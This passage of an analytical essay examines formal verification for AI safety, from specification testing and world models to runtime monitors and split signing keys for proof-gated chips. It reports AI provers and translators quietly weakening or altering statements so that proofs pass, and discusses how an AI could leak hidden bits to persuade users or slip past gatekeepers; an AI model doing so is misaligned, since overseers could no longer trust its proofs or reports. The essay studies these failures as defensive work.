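A proof doesn't check whether the specification is right, so people have to test that separately. One way is to prove that the specification implies the expected output for sample inputs, a method that Nik Swamy and Shuvendu Lahiri call small proof-oriented tests. For a sorting program, the engineer asks the verifier to prove, using only the specification, that sorting 3, 1, 2 gives 1, 2, 3. If the specification also allows 1, 2, 3, 10, the proof fails, which shows the engineer where the specification is too weak.

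Feng and Sergey found such proofs too demanding in Lean, so they replaced most of them with tests. They take a sample input with its correct output and check that the specification accepts the pair. Then they change the output slightly, for example by adding 1 to a number or inserting an extra item, and check that the specification rejects it. Given an empty list as input, the weak sorting rule wrongly accepts an output containing just 0, because a single number is always in order and the input had no items to leave out.

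Feng and Sergey ran these tests on 292 specifications from two published collections, whose creators had vetted them as reference examples. They found that 31 of them, about 10%, were too weak. One was for a program that finds the last position of a number in a list and returns −1 if the number isn't there. The specification also accepted −2, because it didn't restrict the answer to real positions.

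The tests assume that each input has only one right answer. A rule for the chip allows many different jobs, so the people writing it would instead need one set of jobs that the rule must accept and another that it must reject.

Another method is to put deliberate errors into a correct program and check whether the specification rules out the altered programs. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives the example of a function that changes capital letters to small ones and vice versa. An AI wrote a specification that covered only small letters and required only that the result be some capital letter, so a program that turned every small letter into Q would satisfy it. The verifier accepted both this specification and an empty one. But the scores based on deliberate errors were 0.94 for an exact specification, 0.36 for the AI's and 0.09 for the empty one. The empty one scored above zero only because the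 verifier failed to prove something unrelated about one of the altered programs.

Opponents may be the best source of wrong answers for testing a specification. On the programming contest site Codeforces, competitors can try to break each other's solutions with awkward inputs, known as hacks. Agarwal and colleagues used these hacks, along with the site's official tests, to judge specifications that AI models wrote for 581 problems. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a specification that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems. GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications passed for 77% when they only had to accept what they should, but for 58% when they also had to reject what they should. Even so, the model wrote a correct program for 153 of 187 problems for which its specification was faulty.

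AI review of the specifications was less reliable than running the tests. GPT-5.3-Codex approved 49 of 191 faulty specifications when it reviewed its own work. Newer models would probably do better, but a regulator could still copy the contest by paying rival laboratories for every job they find that the chip's rule wrongly allows.

All of these tests need somebody to provide the right answers. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) is named after the task of translating what people informally want into specifications that a machine can check. Lahiri argues that "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user", so the practical problem is to ask the user as few questions as possible. TiCoder, a system Lahiri worked on, generates several programs from the same request, finds an input on which they disagree, and asks the user about it. If the request is for the items that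 two lists share, TiCoder might ask whether the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. A user who says no has made clear that each item should appear only once, without reading any formal logic.

In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. The study was small and used short benchmark problems. Experts who read specifications directly also make mistakes. For the same task, Lahiri gives a specification that expert reviewers had rated "strong". It required every item in the result to be in both lists, but not every shared item to be in the result, so a program that returned nothing would again satisfy it.

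### Proving an easier statement

AI systems now write many specifications as well as the proofs, and they sometimes replace the statement somebody asked for with an easier one. *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* (Jones, 2026) calls this a particularly insidious kind of bug, because the proof of the new statement can be valid.

*FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI systems change a claim's meaning when translating it into Lean, by giving them false mathematical claims. A faithful translation of a false claim is also false, so if a prover can prove the translation, the system must have changed the meaning. One claim was that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, since 3ˣ⁺² is 9 times 3ˣ. A system called Kimina made x a whole number in its translation. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the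 translation could be proved.

All four specialised translation systems often turned false claims into provable ones, and those best at translating true claims did it most often. General-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.7 did it much less often.

It needn't involve intent to deceive. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a tool that checks students' proofs by translating each step into Lean. Experts judged that the tool misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, a student had made a small slip, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, and the step as written didn't compile. The tool kept revising its translation until it compiled, and so corrected the mistake it was supposed to find.

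An AI that writes a specification from existing code may also copy the code's bugs. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested this with faulty programs. On two groups of them, GPT-5.4-mini wrote 38 specifications that were wrong because of the faulty code and 25 that were merely too weak. The 38 are mistaken in the sense above, and a proof that a program meets one of them only confirms the program's existing behavior.

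An AI does not always choose the easier statement to prove. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that a mistake in the project's trusted base had weakened one of the theorems Claude was supposed to prove. Claude proved the stronger version from the original paper anyway, although the weaker one would have been easier. But *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) points out that an AI agent has an incentive to weaken a statement if it is rewarded only for completing the proof.

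The usual remedy is to lock the statement before proving starts. *FormaTheoria* (2026) describes a system that records a hash of every statement and rejects an agent's work if any hash has changed. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026), a separate agent writes each statement before the prover sees it. *Turing Agent* (2026) also uses separate agents, and adds a review that compares the formal statement, including any new definitions, with the original text.

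The proof-gated chip already has this protection against the lab's AI, because the chip itself determines what each proof must establish. The AI could still do harm earlier, if the government used it, or an AI with similar tendencies, to translate the rule "no job may help make a pathogen" into formal logic.

### Checking the question

Tegmark and Omohundro want to keep the writing of specifications "in the hands of humans, but assisted by AGI", which would check for omissions. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, similarly has people check the question while the verifier checks the answer. This makes sense because a question can be far shorter than its answer. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), the formal proof contains 29,500 intermediate theorems, but to know what it proves, a reader needs only the one-line statement and the definitions behind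 it.

But Fermat's Last Theorem is an unusually favourable example. Its statement is about whole numbers and powers, which mathematicians defined long ago. Miranda suspects that most of what people care about, even love, could be expressed mathematically, but the expression might not be short. Tolmach and Klaus list some of the questions that someone must settle before proving anything about a queue that several programs share, such as whether items must leave in the order they arrived, whether the computer can run out of memory, and which operations another program can interrupt. A rule about pathogens would need answers to many more questions, along with a list of genomes and a definition of what counts as a match.

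An AI could draft all of this in an afternoon, and people might not be able to review it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rule has 5,000 lines, that each has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious mistake, and that reviewers catch 90% of the mistakes. The chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

For a ten-line rule, it would be 0.1%. The reviewers would probably also do worse on the long rule, because people get tired and skim. If they approve it because the AI's summary sounds right, people have kept the job only in name. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technology but gains little confidence from hearing that a system is "formally verified", because people use the term to mean many different things.

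Better tools would help. Succinct found most of the problems in its own project only after building software that made the formal statements readable. Theorem's *lf-lean* proposes specification generators, which produce the specifications for a whole class of tasks, so that people can review the generator once. This suits similar tasks, such as the 123 libraries, but would help less if a government writes only one rule about pathogens.

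People who write a long rule could also prove short theorems about it. For example, they could prove that no job that obeys the 5,000 lines can output a complete smallpox genome. Far more people could read that theorem than could read the rule, and a mistake elsewhere in the rule couldn't make it false. Together with a list of sample jobs and prizes for finding gaps, a few dozen such theorems would probably catch most weak and mistaken rules. The objection is therefore strongest against people who expect to check a long specification just by reading it.

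None of this settles a contested rule. TiCoder's questions work because one user knows the answer. If two governments give different answers about a job that studies wheat rust, they learn exactly where they disagree. That may help their negotiators, but the governments still have to agree on the rule.

*Provably safe systems* warns that corporations have become better at regulatory capture, in which an industry gains influence over the officials who regulate it. A lab that can't bribe the proof checker can still offer a well-paid job to the official who keeps the list of genomes. Removing one genome from the list would help the lab more than bribing an inspector, because every chip would then allow work with that genome.

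If the government has to publish the rule, the change would at least be public, whereas a bribed inspector only has to keep quiet. But no test can expose a rigged list the way a false proof exposes a rigged checker. Honest experts also disagree about what belongs on the list, so the official can always claim that the choice was an honest one.

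## How a theorem connects to the world

A rule that no output may match 200 letters of a listed genome concerns only the contents of a file, so the proof-gated chip can enforce it without modeling any biology. But the government wanted to prevent epidemics, and a proof that a job won't cause one would need a mathematical description of everything that might follow from the job: who uses the output, what a laboratory can build from it, and what the result does in a human body.

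*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a framework for proofs of this kind. Tegmark and Omohundro are co-authors.

### Three parts and an "if"

The framework has three parts. A world model describes how an AI system's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or other quantitative guarantee, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the model. For a delivery drone, the model might cover wind, batteries and the people below, and the specification might be that the drone never falls on anyone.

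The guarantee usually has the form

Pₘ(π violates φ) ≤ p

which means that in model m, system π violates specification φ with probability at most p. The small m matters a great deal. Suppose one engineer models the drone in still air and proves that it falls on someone in at most one flight in a million. Another includes gusts and can prove only one in a thousand. Both proofs are valid and a sound checker will accept both, but neither contains a weather forecast.

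The checker therefore certifies that the risk is at most p if the world behaves like the model, but it never certifies the model itself. In Dalrymple and colleagues' formal definition, the model is one of the verifier's inputs and must cover all potential future effects that bear on the specification. No verifier can test whether it does, because an effect that nobody thought of doesn't appear in any of the verifier's inputs.

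Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A neural network that simulates the world in ways nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom, and causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher. A specification that holds in every possible world, and so needs no model, ranks highest. The chip's limit on operations comes close to that level because its proof needs a model of the chip but not of anything outside it.

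Testing also depends on assumptions. When a self-driving car covers a million miles without trouble, its makers may infer that it fails less than once in a million miles. That inference no longer holds if other drivers become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so critics can challenge them.

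### A hundred times the proved risk

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI designs drugs and a valid proof bounds the chance that any one design harms someone at one in a million. Experts think there is a 1% chance that the model omits a pathway, perhaps through drug residues in rivers. If the pathway exists, 1% of designs cause harm through it. The overall risk per design is then about

0.000001 + (0.01 × 0.01) = 0.000101

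or one in ten thousand, a hundred times the proved figure. A better proof would hardly help.

| Chance that the model omits the pathway | Overall risk if the proof gives one in a million | Overall risk if the proof gives one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a million | 0.001 in a million |
| 0.1% | 11 in a million | 10 in a million |
| 1% | 101 in a million | 100 in a million |
| 10% | 1,001 in a million | 1,000 in a million |

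These averages don't show that the pathway exists either for every design or for none. If the company makes a million designs, there is a 99% chance that at most about one does harm, and a 1% chance that about 10,000 do.

Experience can therefore also reveal the error. If the harm shows quickly, 500 harmless designs would cut the chance that the pathway exists from 1% to less than 0.01%, and the overall risk to under two in a million, so the company should start slowly. But if the residues take ten years to hurt anyone, the first 500 designs are no evidence that the pathway is absent, and if the harm is an epidemic, finding out this way is too dangerous.

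Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar calculation for plans with many steps. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, they put the chance that the proved property holds in reality at no less than

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in 10,000, this is about 90% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for 10,000. Short plans are much safer, but ε is someone's estimate of how good the model is and can't be derived from the proof.

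### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* starts with the difference between symbols and the world. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. The proofs covered the computer's internal design, but not the landing or even a faulty transistor. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

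Dickson adds four objections. The worst threats from AI are too complex to model. Nobody can measure the starting conditions that an accurate model would need. AI won't help much with modelling until it is so powerful that the help comes too late. And a buyer can't tell whether the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes.

Nora Ammann, another of the framework's co-authors, concedes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the guarantees are about a model. She denies that they promise perfect safety, since a proof can also establish an upper limit on a probability or show that an estimate will converge on the truth given enough computing time. This describes the framework fairly, though *Provably safe systems* had used stronger language.

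Imperfect models can be useful. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. But a terrorist or a hostile AI, unlike a river, might search for the load that the engineer forgot.

The proposed answer to the objection about the machine on the table is cryptographic authentication and hardware such as flexHEG. This would work if the hardware could withstand tampering by its owner, but current processors can't.

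AI has since become very good at writing proofs, as Dickson had expected. Dickson's doubt was about models and specifications. The reply proposes that AI draft models and look for counterexamples while people audit the results, because a fully automatic process could pass on an AI's mistakes or deceptions. Models are harder to audit than proofs, because no small program can reject a bad model the way one can reject a bad proof.

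Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This inference seems hasty. The AI needs to be right about only one pathway to harm for its plan to work, whereas a safety proof needs a model that covers all of them. The AI's knowledge may also be stored in a neural network that nobody can audit.

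### Allowing more than can happen

The best part of the reply concerns models that over-approximate, which means that they allow everything that can really happen and probably much that can't. Let R be the set of things that can happen and M the set that the model allows. If

R ⊆ M, and everything in M is safe

then everything in R is safe. The checker confirms only the second condition. The first is still a claim about the world, but it can be much easier to defend than a prediction.

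A delivery robot's model, for example, can let a pedestrian move in any direction at up to 8 metres a second, a fast run, so it doesn't need to predict where she will walk. Suppose the robot travels at 2 metres a second and can stop within one second. In that second, she covers at most 8 metres and the robot at most 2. So if the robot brakes whenever anyone comes within 10 metres, it will have stopped before they meet. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend treating human behaviour in roughly this way, by defining a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to cover all of them.

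The drawback is that the robot can't cross a busy square. A cyclist travelling at 12 metres a second also falls outside M, so the robot could hit her even if the proof is correct.

Over-approximation largely answers the objection about starting conditions. Dickson pointed out that a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, a millionth of the whole, took up 1.4 petabytes of data. But engineers who want to show that a machine's temperature stays below 50 degrees can start from a range of temperatures and don't need the position of every molecule.

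Dickson argued that predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating a whole human body, which has some 36 trillion cells. A leading simulation in 2022 covered only 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. The reply proposes checking every protein of the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus in, it can't infect people. This test would also block some useful gene therapies, but it replaces one infeasible simulation with many small ones.

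Each small simulation would have to be right or err only on the side of caution. The test also covers only one kind of harm. Dickson noted that someone could use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a dangerous sequence directly into a human cell. A virus that kills wheat would also pass the test.

In a comment on the reply, Omohundro proposes leaving the biology out of the proof. A biosafety board would list the permitted DNA sequences, and the synthesis machine would provably make nothing else. Engineers could verify that far more easily, but the board would then have to judge what is harmful.

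Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whose talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* the reply also addresses, disagreed, calling it "risible" to claim that over-approximations can be both sound and useful here. A model that allows almost anything is sound, but no action can pass verification against it.

According to the reply, the framework suits subjects with solid science and little chaos, such as electricity grids and supply chains. It does not suit chatbots, because natural language is too open, or problems that depend on what particular people do. Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates talk about well-understood domains when asked whether the method is feasible, and about the dangers of near-future AI when asked why it matters. The reply answers that many narrow uses, such as securing power grids, would leave a dangerous AI fewer ways to do damage. That is plausible, but it does not answer Dickson's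 objection for misinformation or for any AI that people release into an open environment.

### Monitors and backups

A model may be wrong, so it makes sense to use a runtime monitor, which compares what happens with what the model allows and hands control to a safer system when the two disagree. Hatfield-Dodds thought monitors were an excellent idea but pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. They are still worth having because the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and the monitor checks whether it is.

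The reply describes one such arrangement, the black-box simplex architecture. An untrusted AI flies the drone, and a simple backup controller can land it safely from a known range of positions and speeds. Before each move, the system predicts where the drone will be two steps later. If the backup could no longer land it safely from there, the backup takes over at once. Nobody has to prove anything about the AI's whole flight. The design answers Dickson's complaint that guarantees would last only a short time, because the system can keep renewing a short guarantee.

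A monitor that switches to a backup works only where there is a safe state to return to. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching off a self-driving car's controller in traffic would be dangerous, so the backup must be able to bring the car to a safe stop. No backup for a DNA synthesiser can recall a virus after its release. A monitor also can't react to what nobody measures, such as drug residues in a river.

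### A speed limit for the mind

According to the reply, the framework is for AI systems that may be unsafe to talk to because they could exploit human psychology. A commenter asked how anyone would over-approximate people's responses to such a system. The pedestrian has a top speed, but nobody knows a similar limit on what a clever message can persuade a person to do.

The reply comes closest to answering this in a passage about hidden messages. If the AI must prove that its answer is the only correct one, it can choose only whether to give or withhold that answer, which conveys one bit of information. If about 1,000 different answers are acceptable, the choice among them can convey about 10 bits, and the designers could cap that number instead of requiring a unique answer.

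Another commenter turned this into a model of the mind in which people are safe from any message shorter than N bits. The users would have to stop before the total reached N. Nobody knows what N is, so even a thousand one-bit answers, which carry as much information as 125 characters of plain text, might not be safe. The AI might also send extra bits through its response time or energy use.

The scheme could suit an AI that solves formal problems. Advice, teaching and conversation rarely have a single correct answer, so the challenge remains unanswered for most of what people ask of chatbots.

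### ARIA changes course

Hatfield-Dodds also called the framework vaporware and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this was unfair because the idea was less than a year old and ARIA and others were already funding projects that would test it.

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple launched and directed, planned to place a "gatekeeper" between a powerful AI and a system such as an energy network. The gatekeeper would let through only outputs that came with a guarantee. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (April 2025) announced that nine teams across the UK would develop methods for such guarantees.

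That November, ARIA cancelled an £18 million strand on machine learning shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI was improving so fast that ordinary frontier models would soon have most of the skills the strand was supposed to develop. ARIA then dropped a planned funding call for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. A gatekeeper does little good if people can run the same AI without one, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* attributes the change to rapid progress, which it says had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available.

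Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director. Ammann's revised plan from May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects that use AI to help prove software and hardware secure. In its latest call, which is open on a rolling basis, ARIA asks for proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions" and has a separate team attack the results. Work on physical systems continues. In one existing project, researchers interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. ARIA also lists 22 theory projects, whose shared task includes developing languages for over-approximating many kinds of system.

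ARIA's stated reasons do not include any failure of world models. But the programme ends in 2027, and its main demonstrations will now come from cybersecurity, where the world model describes little more than some hardware and what an attacker can do. Even complete success there would do little to settle Dickson's doubts about viruses and human behaviour. Ammann hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve.

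### False readings under a valid proof

Even a perfect model needs facts about the present, and most of these come from sensors. Suppose a regulator fits the polluting factory with a valve that shuts down production when a sensor in the chimney reads 50 or more. If the reading r is always within 5 of the true level x, then while the factory is running

r < 50 and |r − x| ≤ 5, so x < 55

The owner now runs a hose of clean air to the sensor. The sensor reads 3 while the chimney emits 200. The theorem is still true, but one of its assumptions is false, and the owner didn't need to touch the valve, the proof or any secret key.

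Dalrymple and colleagues mention sensors that erase their keys if someone tampers with them. These would stop the owner from altering the sensor or forging its signature, but the owner could still use the hose.

The usual remedy is redundancy. If a camera and a laser scanner each miss a pedestrian once in 1,000 hours, multiplying the rates gives an estimate of one joint failure in a million hours. As with proof checkers, this assumes that the failures are independent. If fog blinds both sensors once in 10,000 hours, they fail together about a hundred times as often as estimated.

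A second sensor in the same chimney would protect against a loose wire but do little against the hose. The regulator would do better with a different kind of evidence from somewhere else, such as a monitor in a neighbour's garden downwind or records of how much fuel the factory buys. If the sources disagree, the system can stop production until somebody finds out why. The owner would then have to falsify all of them consistently, which is much harder, though the factory could bribe the neighbour.

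### Choices that no proof makes

Ammann expects that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust will concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them. Some of those assumptions are about facts that better science might settle, while others are choices.

Somebody has to decide which harms to model. A model of a new drug might include its effects on patients but not on fish, or on a country's citizens but not on people in neighbouring countries. Dalrymple and colleagues say collective deliberation should ideally set the criteria for acceptable risk. ARIA's programme includes research on how people with different attitudes to risk could bargain over those criteria.

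The modellers must also choose how far ahead to look. A short horizon makes the proof easier and the model more reliable, but it can miss delayed harm. One of the framework's examples is an AI that proposes ways to stabilise the climate by geoengineering. Such a scheme could pass every test over five years and still cause damage after fifty.

Unknown pathways are even harder to account for, because nobody can list them. In the drug example, an expert who puts the chance of an omission at 0.1% gets an overall risk of 11 in a million, while one who puts it at 10% gets 1,001 in a million. If the legal limit were 100 in a million, the decision would depend on this guess and hardly at all on the proof. The framework allows a model to contain a range of probabilities, and a guarantee must then hold even in the worst case. But somebody still has to choose the range, and if it is wide enough, no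 drug could be approved.

Finally, somebody has to declare the model good enough to use. Dalrymple and colleagues point to other safety-critical industries, where developers must state their assumptions and regulators can challenge them. Writing the model down has the same advantage. But the developer profits from a short list of harms, and a bribed modeller only has to leave out a pathway to harm, which may not be discovered until someone is hurt. Paying rival experts to look for omissions would help, as it would with specifications.

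On the proof-gated chip, approving a model would only require signing a file. The chip would accept the model from anyone who had the right key.

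## Who holds the keys and can change the rules

If one official holds the key that signs the chips' rules, a single bribe could allow forbidden jobs on every chip. The designers could avoid this by fixing the rules permanently in the silicon, but then any mistake would last as long as the chips do. A government that wrote "every genome" where it meant "any genome" could never correct the rule, and no one could fix a soundness bug in the proof checker. Lean's official kernel needed several fixes in the summer of 2026.

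A chip's rules must be changeable for errors in them to be fixed, but this makes the chip only as trustworthy as the people who can change the rules. The usual response is to allow changes but split the power to make them among several people.

### Splitting a key

The chip could store the public keys of five people and accept new rules only if at least three of those people have signed them. In general, a k-of-n scheme lets any k of the n key holders act together, but no fewer.

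The holders can also share a single key, with a method Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. A dealer picks a straight line that has height 7 at position 0, such as y = 7 + 4x, and gives the holders its heights at positions 1, 2 and 3, which are 11, 15 and 19. Any two holders can draw the line and read off the 7. A holder who knows only the 11 can draw a line from it to any height at position 0, so one share doesn't reveal the key. Real schemes use remainders, as Pedersen commitments do, because shares made with ordinary whole numbers can reveal a little about the key. To require three holders instead of two, the dealer uses a parabola.

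Whoever runs the computer that recovers a key this way could keep a copy. Threshold signing avoids this problem because the whole key never has to exist in one place. Each holder uses a share to calculate part of a signature, and k parts combine into an ordinary signature. The holders can also create their shares jointly, without a dealer.

### Five holders

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of five holders has a 5% chance of being corrupt and a 5% chance of losing the key, all independently. If changing the rules takes all five signatures, the chance that corrupt holders can change them by themselves is

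0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0000003

or about three in ten million. But a single lost key then stops everyone from signing, and the chance of at least one loss is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

If three signatures are enough, corrupt holders take control when at least three of the five are corrupt. There are ten ways to choose three people from five and five ways to choose four, so the chance is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

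Nobody can sign if at least three holders lose their keys, which has the same chance.

| Signatures needed | Corrupt holders can change the rules | Too few keys left to sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

Three of five looks like a good compromise in the table, which leaves out that a corrupt holder can also refuse to sign. If a rival pays holders to refuse, each has a nearly 10% chance of being unavailable, and the chance of deadlock under three of five rises from 0.12% to about 0.8%.

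Lost keys also accumulate. If the 5% is a yearly risk and nobody checks for ten years, there is a 32% chance that at least three of the five keys will be lost by then. If the holders check every year and replace any lost keys, the chance of a deadlock within the ten years is about 1.2%.

As with proof checkers, the least realistic assumption is that the holders are independent. If there is a 1% chance that a secret order from one government corrupts all five, the chance of capture is at least 1% whatever the threshold. For the scheme that needs all five signatures, this is about 32,000 times the figure in the table. The holders might also own shares in the same laboratory or hope for jobs there. Unlike a proof checker, a corrupt holder can recruit others by offering them part of the bribe. Five officials from one ministry may therefore provide little more security than one.

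### Two elections

Even experts can choose the wrong threshold. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) held its 2025 election with Helios, an online system that keeps votes encrypted. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier on Security, 2025) quotes the association's explanation that three trustees each held part of the key and all three were needed to decrypt the result, so that no two could collude to determine the outcome or read individual votes. One trustee permanently lost their part, so nobody could find out who had won.

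The association had to repeat the election for seven posts. heise online's *WTF* comments that the cryptographers had apparently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. With the 5% figures above, requiring all three trustees gives a one in 8,000 chance of collusion and a 14% chance of losing the result. The IACR now requires only two of the three, which makes both chances about 0.7% and collusion 58 times as likely as before.

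A commenter on Schneier's blog noticed that two trustees could now collude, which the original design was supposed to prevent. Another recommended requiring three of five keys, which would still stop any two trustees from colluding and would survive the loss of two keys.

*When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025) reposts the association's announcement, which calls the loss an honest mistake. A rule that everyone must take part gives each person a veto, even if no one intended it. In another election, a trustee who wanted to block the result could also claim to have made an honest mistake, and that would be hard to disprove.

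Keys can also fail together. On March 8, 2026, all the keys to the electronic ballot box in the Swiss canton of Basel City failed, and Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel* (2026) reports that officials could not count 2,048 votes in a national referendum. Reversemode's *A Swiss E-Voting Mystery* (2026) compares the official statements with the system's code and concludes that three secure USB keys suffered either an extraordinary glitch or sabotage. If each key had an independent 5% chance of failing, all three would fail together once in 8,000 elections. Prosecutors found grounds for an initial suspicion of electoral fraud, according to Swissinfo, and the canton suspended its e-voting trial until the end of the year.

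The IACR could hold its vote again, but if nobody can sign updates for the proof-gated chip, every chip already in use keeps its current rules and bugs.

### The internet's root key

The domain name system turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Digital signatures let a computer check that nobody has altered the address on its way, and the chain of signatures starts from a single root key. *Inside the Room*, by ICANN, which coordinates the system, explains that the root key signs a second key, which signs the data at the top of the system. Someone who broke this chain could send people to malicious sites without their noticing.

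The root key sits inside tamper-resistant devices in two guarded facilities. PTI is the ICANN affiliate that looks after the key, and its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to activate a device. None of the seven may be affiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign, the company that holds the second key. Each officer carries a metal key to a safe deposit box in the facility, not a part of the root key. The box contains a card that helps activate the device. The policy publishes the PIN for all the cards, 11223344, so security must depend on controlling who can reach them.

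Reaching the root zone's key-signing keys takes at least seven people. PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires an administrator and a witness to open the room, two safe controllers to open the safes, and three officers to open their boxes. Assuming that 5% of trusted people are dishonest, PTI puts the chance of finding enough people willing to collude at less than one in a million.

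That is plausible. The chance that at least three of seven officers are dishonest is about 0.38%. Each safe has two possible controllers, so the chance that at least one of them is dishonest is 9.75%. With a single administrator and a single witness, the overall chance is

0.0038 × 0.0975² × 0.05² ≈ 0.00000009

or nine in 100 million. But if conspirators could choose among ten administrators and ten witnesses, it would be about six in a million. Adding people to a role makes it easier to fill in an emergency and also easier to corrupt. The calculation also assumes independence, although several of these people may work for the same organisation. Using outsiders as officers is therefore probably worth more than the arithmetic suggests.

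Seven other outsiders hold shares of a key that protects the backups, and five of them are needed to restore that key. Every year they must prove that they still have their shares, so that losses don't accumulate unnoticed. *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, a guide for these volunteers, says both groups should be ready to travel to a facility for an emergency ceremony on 48 to 72 hours' notice.

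PTI uses the key at public ceremonies about four times a year. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) provides files from the August 12 ceremony in California, including footage from three cameras, the annotated script, the signing computer's logs, and a full copy of its operating system with a hash. Conspirators would therefore have to deceive everyone who watches or checks these files, or use the key at another time without leaving a trace in the building's logs and video.

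Replacing the root key is also a public process. The old key signs the new one, and most computers accept the new key after seeing it for 30 days, according to CircleID. Someone who stole the old key could also start a replacement, but everyone else would have a month to notice. The newest key appeared in January 2025 and, according to NOG.fi, was scheduled to take over on October 11, 2026. At the August ceremony, PTI also signed the data needed to reverse the switch if it went wrong.

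The proof-gated chip could copy much of this, including the outsiders, the yearly checks and the waiting period. But the officers control only the use of the key. A committee of PTI and ICANN representatives can amend the practice statement, and it alone decides which changes are too minor to require notice. In April 2020, when the pandemic had stopped most travel, a revision of the key policy let the operators prepare signatures further ahead in a disaster. The change was sensible, and it shows that the committee has a power the officers lack. Five of the seven officers could stop the ceremonies by staying away if they disliked a change, but the policy requires emergency procedures for when too few officers are available.

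### Rules that several states must sign

Rival states would probably not accept a committee that could rewrite the rules for their AI chips. For flexHEG, the proposed security device around an AI chip, Aarne and Petrie suggest that a few major states or blocs act as approvers. The manufacturer would put the approvers' public keys into each device during assembly, much as it fuses in the device's own secret key. Rule changes would then reach the device as firmware updates signed by the approvers.

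| Part of the scheme | Abuse it prevents | Power it creates |
|---|---|---|
| Every approver must sign a change | Some states rewrite the rules to harm another | Each approver can veto any change |
| Each update expires after about three months | A state keeps using old rules after others have moved on | Approvers can threaten to let every device lock |
| A majority can extend the current update | One approver holds all the devices hostage | A majority can preserve old rules, or demand something for an extension |
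| The device always permits a baseline of computation | Approvers shut down ordinary users | Anyone can keep running small jobs, including harmful ones |
| Rules limit what future rules may say | Later approvers pass abusive rules | The first approvers bind their successors |

Aarne and Petrie point out that under unanimity the most risk-tolerant approver largely determines how much risk the whole system accepts. Suppose five states are considering a ban on a new kind of training run, and they would support it if the chance of disaster exceeded 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 10% respectively. If all five must sign, the ban passes only when the risk exceeds 10%, whereas with three signatures required it would pass above 3%. Adding a sixth state to the unanimous group could raise the 10% threshold but not lower it.

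Once the ban exists, lifting it would again take all five signatures, so the state that accepts only 1% would decide. The first set of rules is especially important because unanimity protects whatever rules are already in force.

The approvers could vote instead. If a change needs 10 of 15 votes, a state with six votes can block it, but a state with five can be outvoted. The other states might then slow down a type of chip used mainly by the outvoted state, perhaps to force it to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on a veto. They add that a state might accept majority rule if it didn't know whether it would end up in the majority.

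### When an update expires

An expiry date keeps everyone on the same rules, but it also means that chips shut down if negotiations fail. A state that had secretly learned to bypass its own devices could refuse to sign anything, and after three months only its chips would still work. Letting a majority extend the current update removes this threat.

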